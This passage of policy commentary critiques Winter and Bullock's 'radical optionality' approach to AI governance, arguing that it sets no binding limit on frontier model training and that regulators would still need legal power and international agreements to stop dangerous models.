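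But radical optionality does not include a binding limit on frontier AI. A government could adopt every recommendation while its companies trained larger models as fast as before. Companies that accepted reporting rules because compliance cost little would have much more reason to fight a later cap, and by then they might be richer and more important to national security. The proposed information-sharing among allies would not show the United States what China was training, or give China any reason to stop.

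Winter and Bullock warn that governments must not wait until the risks are "unmistakable" before they start building capacity. The same warning applies to using that capacity. A well-informed regulator might recognise a dangerous model sooner, but it would still need the legal power to stop the developer. An international limit would also need an agreement with rival governments, which could take years to negotiate.
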